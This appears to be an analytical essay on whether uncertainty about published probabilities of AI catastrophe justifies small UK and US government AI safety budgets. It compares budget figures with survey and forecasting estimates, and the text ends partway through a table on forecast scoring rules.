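# Does doubt about AI catastrophe probabilities justify small government AI safety budgets?

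## The dispute and the budgets it concerns

Several governments now pay for work on AI safety. They test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, fund research into keeping such systems under control, and write standards for the companies that build them. The best-known public bodies doing this work are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One argument for funding them is that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity. Researchers' and forecasters' estimates of the probability range from well below one per cent to well above ten. The budgets look very small even against the lower estimates. AISI has tens of millions of pounds a year, and CAISI has about ten million dollars. The dispute is over whether distrust of the estimates makes budgets of that size reasonable.

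### The defence and the reply

Defenders of small budgets argue that a government should give the people whose money it spends reasons they can check. Engineers can justify a flood barrier with records of past floods, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. The published probabilities of AI catastrophe, which come from surveys, forecasting tournaments and individuals, rest on personal judgement. The people making these judgements disagree enormously, many of them work in the field whose importance they are estimating, and no event has yet shown which of them judges well. A treasury that set budgets by such numbers would have no principled way to refuse the next group with a frightening estimate. On this view, it would do better to fund modest work that is useful in any case, such as testing how much models help hackers, and wait for evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton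 University, have argued in a well-known essay that the probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

Critics of small budgets can grant nearly all of this. Doubt about a probability is a reason to lower it, and perhaps to fund better evidence, but not to act as though it were zero. Suppose an official thinks a published figure of 5 per cent is so badly founded that she cuts it to a hundredth of its value, or 1 in 2,000. Safety regulators act on much smaller risks of death, and this risk falls on an entire population at once. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued along these lines using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the economist Charles Jones has used a model of optimal spending to recommend large budgets. If they are right, a defender of small budgets cannot just show that the estimates are bad, but must show either that their flaws bring the true probability close to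 zero or that estimates of this kind should not enter the decision at all.

### Justification and cause

The phrase "a rational response to doubt" combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that doubt of this sort would support a small budget if a government took proper account of it. The second is that such doubt actually led someone to set the budget where it is.

Whether a small AI safety budget is justified is a separate question from whether doubt caused it. A finance ministry might never have looked at a probability of AI catastrophe and might fund its testing institute by adding a little to last year's figure. If the sceptics are right about the probabilities, that budget is justified, but only by luck, because the ministry was not responding to doubt. Analysts at a second ministry might read the surveys, find them worthless, and advise against spending. Doubt would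 then be the cause of the small budget, but the analysts' sincerity would not show that they had reasoned well.

The distinction between explaining the budgets and justifying them matters in practice. If doubt explains the budgets but doesn't justify them, better forecasting or a better argument might change them. If doubt plays no part in setting them, advocates who focus on defending the probabilities are addressing the wrong obstacle, however good their case. A sound argument for what a government does is also weak evidence that the government acted on that argument.

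### The spending test

Judging whether a budget is justified requires a way to convert a probability into a sum of money. The usual method is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of $1,000, for example, has an expected value of $100. Cost-benefit analysis applies this idea to public policy. The analyst puts a money value on a policy's effects, weights the uncertain ones by their probabilities, and compares the total with what the policy costs.

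When the effect is fewer deaths, the analyst needs a value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount a government uses to value preventing one expected death. In the United States it is about $10 million. Economists infer the VSL largely from how much money people demand or give up for small changes in their own risk of death, so it is not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 workers each want an extra $100 a year to accept an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed at work, together they want $10 million for one expected death.

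These pieces yield a simple test. A government should spend on a programme if

**probability of catastrophe × relative risk reduction × value of the lives at stake > cost of the programme.**

The relative risk reduction is the fraction of the existing risk that the programme removes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance over the next ten years of a flood that would kill 1,000 people, and that the flood barrier would halve that chance. The barrier then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 expected deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, this benefit is worth $50 million, so the barrier passes if it costs less than that.

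The third term becomes very large for an AI catastrophe. The United States has about 340 million residents, and 340 million times $10 million is $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the country's annual output. A VSL is still appropriate even though nobody could pay such a sum, because a safety programme changes each resident's risk by a small amount, and economists estimate a VSL from small changes in risk. If the spending were large enough to make people noticeably poorer, a fixed VSL would overstate the benefit, because poorer people will pay less for safety. The sum is also conservative in one respect, since it leaves out people in other countries and everyone not yet born.

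The test is easy to misuse. The probability and the cost must cover matching periods. A risk spread over a century cannot justify a single year's budget without an estimate of how much of that risk the year's spending can affect. The test must also be applied to each increase in spending. Even if the first $10 million for a testing institute was well spent, the next $90 million may not be, since later money may buy less. And a programme can pass the test even when the same money would do more good elsewhere.

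Doubt about the published probabilities affects only the first term, the probability of catastrophe. A sceptic may instead question the relative risk reduction, arguing that a government testing institute could do nothing to stop a catastrophe. This objection may be strong, since there is little data on what such institutes prevent. But it would apply equally if everyone agreed on the probability, so it does not support the claim that unreliable probabilities justify small budgets.

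### What Britain and the United States spend

Britain's accounts are simpler. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). These figures are a guide, because the department intends to move money between years and programmes as needs change. According to a footnote, AISI's funding reflects activity planned to maintain its current operations. The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a cut of 9 per cent in cash terms, and inflation will reduce the budget's value further. At 2 per cent inflation a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy roughly what £57 million buys in 2026/27. The department's total research budget for the four years from 2026/27 is £58.5 billion and grows in real terms. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4 per cent of that total. The National Measurement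 System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, receives more than twice as much as AISI.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the £240 million is part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies. The institute that studies AI's risks therefore receives about an eighth of the package.

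The American figure is smaller and less settled. CAISI is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the law, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement in general and "up to" $10 million to CAISI, so CAISI's funding has a maximum but no guaranteed minimum.

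The proposals for fiscal 2027 diverge. The White House asked for a good deal more, requesting $27 million for CAISI and 34 new staff positions for NIST's AI work, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's background paper for a July hearing. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million, though about two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added the year before. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI and directed that part of it pay for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways of verifying where the chips are.

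Senate appropriators did not publish their draft until 12 November (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate line for CAISI. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final funding levels as unsettled.

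A separate bill would authorise CAISI, establishing the office in law and setting a funding level that later appropriations may or may not meet. The bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thought this was too little. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying, according to Roll Call, that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". At a hearing the next month, he again put the need at close to $100 million a year. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more, citing the difficulty of recruiting experts whom private companies pay far better.

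Obernolte was uncertain about the cost of CAISI's job, which is the right-hand side of the spending test. He did not say he doubted the probability of a catastrophe. According to the House Science Committee's record of the same session, members expanded the job by voice vote, adding a duty to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously, but the authorised sum stayed at $20 million.

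Since August, the office has changed more than its budget has. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, says the office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If test results no longer reach the public or other researchers, the same $10 million may well reduce risk less than before. Some of the critics' opponents, however, expect closer ties to the president to bring the office more prominence and money.

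Figures for other governments are harder to compare with these. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, or about C$10 million a year. Canada's economy is a tenth the size of the American one, so this is a much larger commitment than CAISI's relative to the size of the economy. The European Union's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, but it also promotes the use of AI in European industry. Its total budget would therefore overstate what the EU spends on safety, and any smaller figure depends on how one divides staff time between the two tasks.

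### What counts as safety spending

The AI Office is an extreme case of a problem with every figure above. Governments do not have a separate budget line for preventing AI catastrophe, so a country's total depends on which activities one counts.

Even the narrowest American figure, CAISI's budget, includes money that isn't aimed at preventing catastrophe. According to the House Science Committee, the requested increase for CAISI would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for vulnerabilities and threats to national security, which clearly counts as safety spending. It would also go towards promoting AI "that protects free speech and American values", and the stated purpose of the whole increase includes speeding up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. The House's $15 million includes the grants for chip security. An analyst who wanted to count only the money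 aimed at catastrophe would have to subtract part of CAISI's budget before adding any other spending.

The total is larger if it includes standards and measurement. NIST's AI activities together received $56 million in fiscal 2026, and the White House requested $73 million for 2027. Much of this supports measurement science that would be worth having even if AI posed no danger, but safety tests also depend on reliable measurement, and no published figures separate the two. Some biosecurity spending is also hard to classify. The House Appropriations Committee set aside up to $6 million for NIST to develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can catch people trying to make a pathogen. That money is effectively AI safety spending if one believes that AI is most likely to cause mass death by helping someone build a biological weapon.

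The total depends most on whether it includes enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips, received $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Senate's draft for 2027 would raise that to $414.2 million, and the increase alone is nearly eighteen times CAISI's annual budget. One can argue that this money counts as safety spending because controlling who obtains the chips is the most effective safety measure a government has. An equally reasonable objection is that the bureau's purpose is to keep an advantage over rival states, that much of its work has nothing to do with AI, and that a contest over chips may make a catastrophe more likely. The boundary between the two budgets is also arbitrary. For example, a grant to develop a technique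 for locating chips would appear in CAISI's budget, while the salary of an inspector who used it to catch a smuggler would appear in the bureau's.

Research grants may be the hardest spending to count, because they come out of the budgets of general science agencies. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of computer science in American universities, had about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026. If 0.1% of that went to AI safety research, it would nearly equal CAISI's budget. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded its Safeguarded AI programme from its own budget, separate from the £60 million for AISI.

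The comparison below gives the main figures as shares of gross domestic product (GDP). It assumes annual GDP of about £3 trillion in Britain and $31 trillion in the United States.

| Budget | Amount a year | Amount per million of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | £22 | DSIT |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | £20 | DSIT |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | $0.32 | Roll Call |
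| CAISI, House figure for fiscal 2027 | up to $15 million | $0.48 | House Appropriations Committee |
| CAISI, authorisation bill | $20 million | $0.65 | Roll Call |
| CAISI, White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | $0.87 | House Science Committee |
| CAISI, withdrawn amendment | $100 million | $3.20 | Roll Call |
| All NIST work on AI, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | $1.80 | House Science Committee |
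| All NIST work on AI plus all export control, fiscal 2026 | $291 million | $9.40 | House Science Committee, Senate Appropriations Committee |

AISI costs Britain about 0.002 per cent of GDP, and CAISI costs the United States about 0.00003 per cent. As a share of GDP, AISI's funding is about sixty times CAISI's. With Obernolte's $100 million, CAISI would still have had only a sixth of AISI's share. If both governments saw the same published probabilities and doubted them equally, doubt alone could not explain a difference that large.

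The American total ranges from $10 million to $291 million, a factor of 29, depending on what is counted. If the spending test supports a budget of a few hundred million dollars, whether the United States spends enough depends on whether export control counts as a safety measure, so that question has to be settled first. If the test supports tens of billions, even the highest total falls far short and the question can be left open. In either case, anyone who counts export inspectors' salaries as a cost must also count whatever risk the inspectors remove as a benefit.

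AI companies and charities also pay for safety research, though the companies mostly don't publish comparable accounts of what they spend. Their spending affects the relative risk reduction in the test, because a government's next million reduces risk less if somebody else has already paid for the most useful work, and more if private researchers have left that work undone.

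## Collecting the published probabilities and checking whom they represent

Nobody can measure the first term of the spending test, but an official can find survey answers from AI researchers, forecasters and other experts. Some of the survey questions are about the death of everyone, while others are about the death of a tenth of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control in which perhaps nobody dies. Several give no date. A figure such as "5 per cent" therefore means little until one knows which event the respondents had in mind, by what date, and how they came to be surveyed.

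### The survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, making the survey the largest of its kind. Nearly all respondents judged the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most also answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a more direct question.

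| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

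The second figure should not exceed the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment. People might also deliberately use AI to cause either one. Yet the median doubled when the question specified loss of control as the cause. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adding a 100-year deadline, however, did not change the median.

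Wording had a larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers have more quantitative training and may be less suggestible, but nobody has shown by how much.

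The 5 per cent figure covers disempowerment as well as death, so an analyst who multiplies it by the value of every life in the country will overstate the expected loss. It is also a median, and the answers varied widely. In the first version of the question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Across the three versions, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

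### The forecasting tournament and its sequel

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which required more effort than a short questionnaire. In it, 169 people forecast various threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Some were specialists in a particular threat, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, the institute paid participants partly for predicting one another's answers.

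In their write-up of the AI forecasts, Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent. Only about 30 AI experts answered, compared with 88 superforecasters. Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero.

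Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of paid argument. Part of the disagreement concerned when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times as high, so timing explains only a little of the difference.

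The superforecasters gave AI high priority among the major threats, even though their median probability for extinction was below half a per cent. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants to divide $10,000, the time of 100 researchers and $50 billion among those threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI in dividing the $50 billion. Their answers cover how to divide a fixed sum between catastrophic risks, but do not address how large the sum should be.

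Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so these results do not settle who is right about extinction.

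The institute then recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI, chosen because they disagreed, who spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 working through each other's arguments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the concerned, a ratio of more than 160. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap well, because each group could summarise the other's case accurately. Some of the gap does depend on how the event is defined. When asked for the probability that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic answered 1 per cent and the median concerned participant 32 per cent, a ratio of 32. Because the participants were selected for their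 views, the study cannot show how common either view is.

### Newer panels

These exercises all predate 2024. The institute's current source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and superforecasters and members of the public also take the surveys. In the panel's ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

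Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' forecasts for two futures. If progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the figure is 10 per cent. Combining these into one overall probability requires estimating how likely each future is. That estimate matters more for early dates, because the risk under rapid progress is five times as high as under slow progress for 2100, but more than twelve times as high for 2030.

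| Respondents | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | Hadshar |
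| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

For outcomes by 2100, the LEAP experts' median probability under rapid progress is lower than the XPT experts' unconditional median. Experts may have become less worried, but it is at least as plausible that the difference comes from who answered, since LEAP surveys economists and technologists as well as computer scientists.

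Studies with a lower threshold for catastrophe give much higher probabilities. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), over three rounds in which participants saw each other's reasons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. A $100 billion loss with no deaths is far less severe than the death of a large part of humanity, so these percentages do not belong in the spending test as probabilities of AI catastrophe.

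They also look high compared with LEAP's. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 per cent by 2031, for a much milder event than most of those in the other study. Perhaps the intangible harms explain the difference. The median superforecaster gave the milder event 70 per cent, more than the experts did, and the median member of the public gave it 35 per cent. Superforecasters do not dismiss harm from AI in general, but in 2022 they doubted that it would reach the scale of a global catastrophe.

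### Whom the answers represent

Critics of these figures reasonably suspect that worried people are more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of this effect, in which an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The audience's mean before the event began was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may have contributed to the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction are clearly not a representative sample.

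Self-selection could have substantially biased the AI Impacts survey, because only 15 per cent of those with a working address replied. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues paid participants $50, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and sent repeated reminders. However, the invitations linked to earlier surveys that had attracted publicity, so a recipient who followed the links could have guessed what the questions would cover. Grace and colleagues then compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average, women 66 per cent and highly cited researchers 69 per cent. These imbalances probably matter little, because most such traits were only weakly related to people's views of the outcome, and the median probability given for extinction was 5 per cent in both industry and academia.

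Such a comparison cannot show whether two researchers with the same sex, employer and citation count hold different opinions. Better evidence comes from comparing respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. Those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little. Even if interest in the subject drew people to the survey, replacing every interested respondent with an uninterested one would still leave the median at 5 per cent.

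A harsher assumption is that everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero. The mean would then fall from 16.2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, and the median would fall to zero. The assumption is absurd, since it requires thousands of researchers to be completely certain, but it gives a limit on how far non-response alone could lower the result. That limit depends heavily on which average one uses.

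Even with a perfect response rate, the survey would only measure the opinions of AI researchers, whose choice of career may bias their answers. People who believe AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it, which would bias the estimates downwards, while people who are thrilled by AI's power may be drawn to the field and exaggerate everything about it, including its dangers. The survey gives little evidence that the profession is alarmist, since about 55 per cent of those asked thought that people's concerns about AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. People can also build AI without studying its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Sceptics can take that as a reason to ignore the researchers' 5 per cent estimate,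 though advocates of AI safety spending can reply that people who know little about the risks may underestimate them.

The charge has more force against the XPT's experts. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. One would expect this of people who mostly talk to those who agree with them. For the sequel, Forecasting Research Institute staff recruited the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and through Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. An official should therefore treat these participants' 20 per cent estimate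 as the opinion of a faction.

Attending a meetup doesn't prove bias, because someone who came to believe on good evidence that AI was dangerous would probably seek out others working on the problem. The data cannot show whether attendees were already convinced by the evidence when they joined the community or were persuaded by the community afterward.

Superforecasters have a selection problem too. They earned the title mainly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions, and they have little record on technology or unprecedented events. They are also a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. Hadshar notes that participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction, with medians of 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts. Predicting others' answers well could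 be a sign of good judgement, but superforecasters outscored experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which familiarity might explain. The top fifth of AI experts also consisted of only five people.

An official who distrusts the worried communities can therefore discard the concerned group's 20 per cent and give little weight to the XPT experts' 3 per cent. That leaves the superforecasters' estimates of 0.38 per cent for extinction and 2.13 per cent for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the LEAP experts' 2 to 10 per cent for the latter. Unrepresentative sampling could explain much of the gap between the high and low estimates, but it gives no reason to go below the low ones unless superforecasters are also too worried.

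### What governments have published

An official probability would not depend on who answers surveys, but the 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of emergencies, gives none for AI. The register assigns acute risks, such as floods and pandemics, to bands of likelihood, the lowest of which is below 0.2 per cent. It classes AI as a chronic risk, and chronic risks receive no band.

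The International AI Safety Report has the support of some thirty governments, but independent experts write it. Saeri and colleagues cite it for its list of threats, which range from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. Any probability in such a report would be the opinion of its writers or of the experts they quote. In the United States, a 2022 law requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks. RAND, a research organisation, wrote a 2024 assessment for the department that covers AI, but commissioning a study does not commit the government to any probability in it.

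None of these is an official probability of AI catastrophe, but a government may have published one elsewhere. Ruling that out would require searching many countries' risk assessments, and classified estimates may also exist.

The blank would be evidence of a low probability only if officials were more likely to publish a probability they thought was high, and there are reasons to doubt this. An agency that scores risks from past frequencies will leave every unprecedented risk blank, whether or not it is likely. Ministers may also be slower to release an alarming figure than a reassuring one. Government actions don't reveal officials' estimates either. The Forecasting Research Institute records that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models through an export-control directive. This shows serious concern about who uses the models, but not how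 likely officials think a catastrophe is.

### Converting between periods

Budgets run for a year or a few years, and most of the published probabilities run to 2100. The simplest conversion assumes constant risk, meaning that each year carries the same chance of catastrophe provided none has happened yet. If the probability over *T* years is *P*, the chance of getting through all of them is 1 − *P*, and the probability over a shorter period of *t* years is

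**1 − (1 − *P*)^(*t*/*T*).**

The XPT closed in October 2022, about 7.8 decades before the end of 2100. The AI experts' 3 per cent therefore becomes 1 − 0.97^(1/7.8), or about 0.4 per cent a decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent becomes about 0.05 per cent. Plain division gives almost the same answer for probabilities this small but is less accurate for larger ones. The concerned group's 20 per cent becomes 2.8 per cent a decade, while division gives 2.6. In the AI Impacts survey, only the version with a 100-year limit can be converted, and its 5 per cent becomes about 0.5 per cent a decade.

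A low official score would have settled little, because the experts' 3 per cent by 2100 would just fit into the lowest band. By the same formula, it is about 0.195 per cent over five years, the period that Britain's register uses for accidents and natural hazards.

The forecasters did not make the convenient assumption that risk is constant over time. The institute asked about several dates, so the median forecasts imply a risk per decade for each period. These figures are rough, because the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100.

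| Forecast | Per decade if constant | Now to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 0.07% |
| XPT AI experts, extinction | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe, slow progress | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe, rapid progress | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

("Now" is the date of each forecast, 2022 for the XPT and 2026 for LEAP.)

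There are good reasons for the risk to vary over time. Today's systems may be unable to kill a large part of humanity however people use them, in which case most of the danger begins when much more capable systems arrive. The danger may later fall if people learn to control those systems. A forecaster who expects powerful AI in 2029 will put much of the risk before 2040, while one who expects it in 2060 will put most of the risk after 2060.

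Assuming constant risk can produce huge errors. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent evenly over the century would give about 0.04 per cent by 2030, some 400 times what they forecast. For the LEAP experts' figures under rapid progress, an even spread gives too low a number, 0.6 per cent by 2030 instead of the 1 per cent they forecast. The 2030 forecast is the relevant one for a testing programme whose effects end with its funding. Research that makes later systems safer can also reduce risk after 2030, so the same budget may need two different probabilities depending on what it buys. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 also deserves less trust than their figure for 2100, because it depends more directly on how fast AI advances in the next few years, and they have already underestimated that speed.

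## Judging whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

An official who sets aside the most worried groups still has estimates from about 0.4 to 10 per cent, depending on the event and the respondents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that she should use none of them. They complain about biased samples, but their main claim is that nobody has grounds for any particular probability of human extinction from AI. They are nearly as dismissive of the figures for smaller catastrophes.

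### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. Most everyday risk estimates rest on past cases. A car insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are its reference class, the set of cases it uses to calculate a frequency. Someone has to choose that class. For car accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, different choices might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events leave more room for choice. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

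To estimate the probability of extinction from AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three because they think none bears on the uncertain questions of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could control it.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids as an example. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. They can then use physics, with some data from nuclear weapons tests, to work out how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no such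 model for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the estimates don't cover loss of control.

Even plentiful data can give an unreliable estimate if there is no theory behind the extrapolation. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies the asteroid method to terrorism. A catalogue of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years shows a regular relation between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. Extending this trend to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another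 seven. If the trend bends down very slightly, the estimate is a thousand times too high, and new technology could make it much too low.

The remaining basis for the probabilities is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation rather than quantitative models in the reasons that the forecasting tournament's participants gave. In one scenario, an AI system accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's. The experiment on wording supports their view. As titotal recounts, rewording the question lowered the graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, and at least one of those answers must be wildly wrong.

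### Measuring forecasters' skill

A forecaster who cannot explain her method might still have a good record. Two scores are widely used to compare forecasting records. The **logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 on both, and worse forecasts have logarithmic scores further below 0 and Brier scores further above 0.

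| Forecast | Logarithmic score, no event | Logarithmic score, event | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
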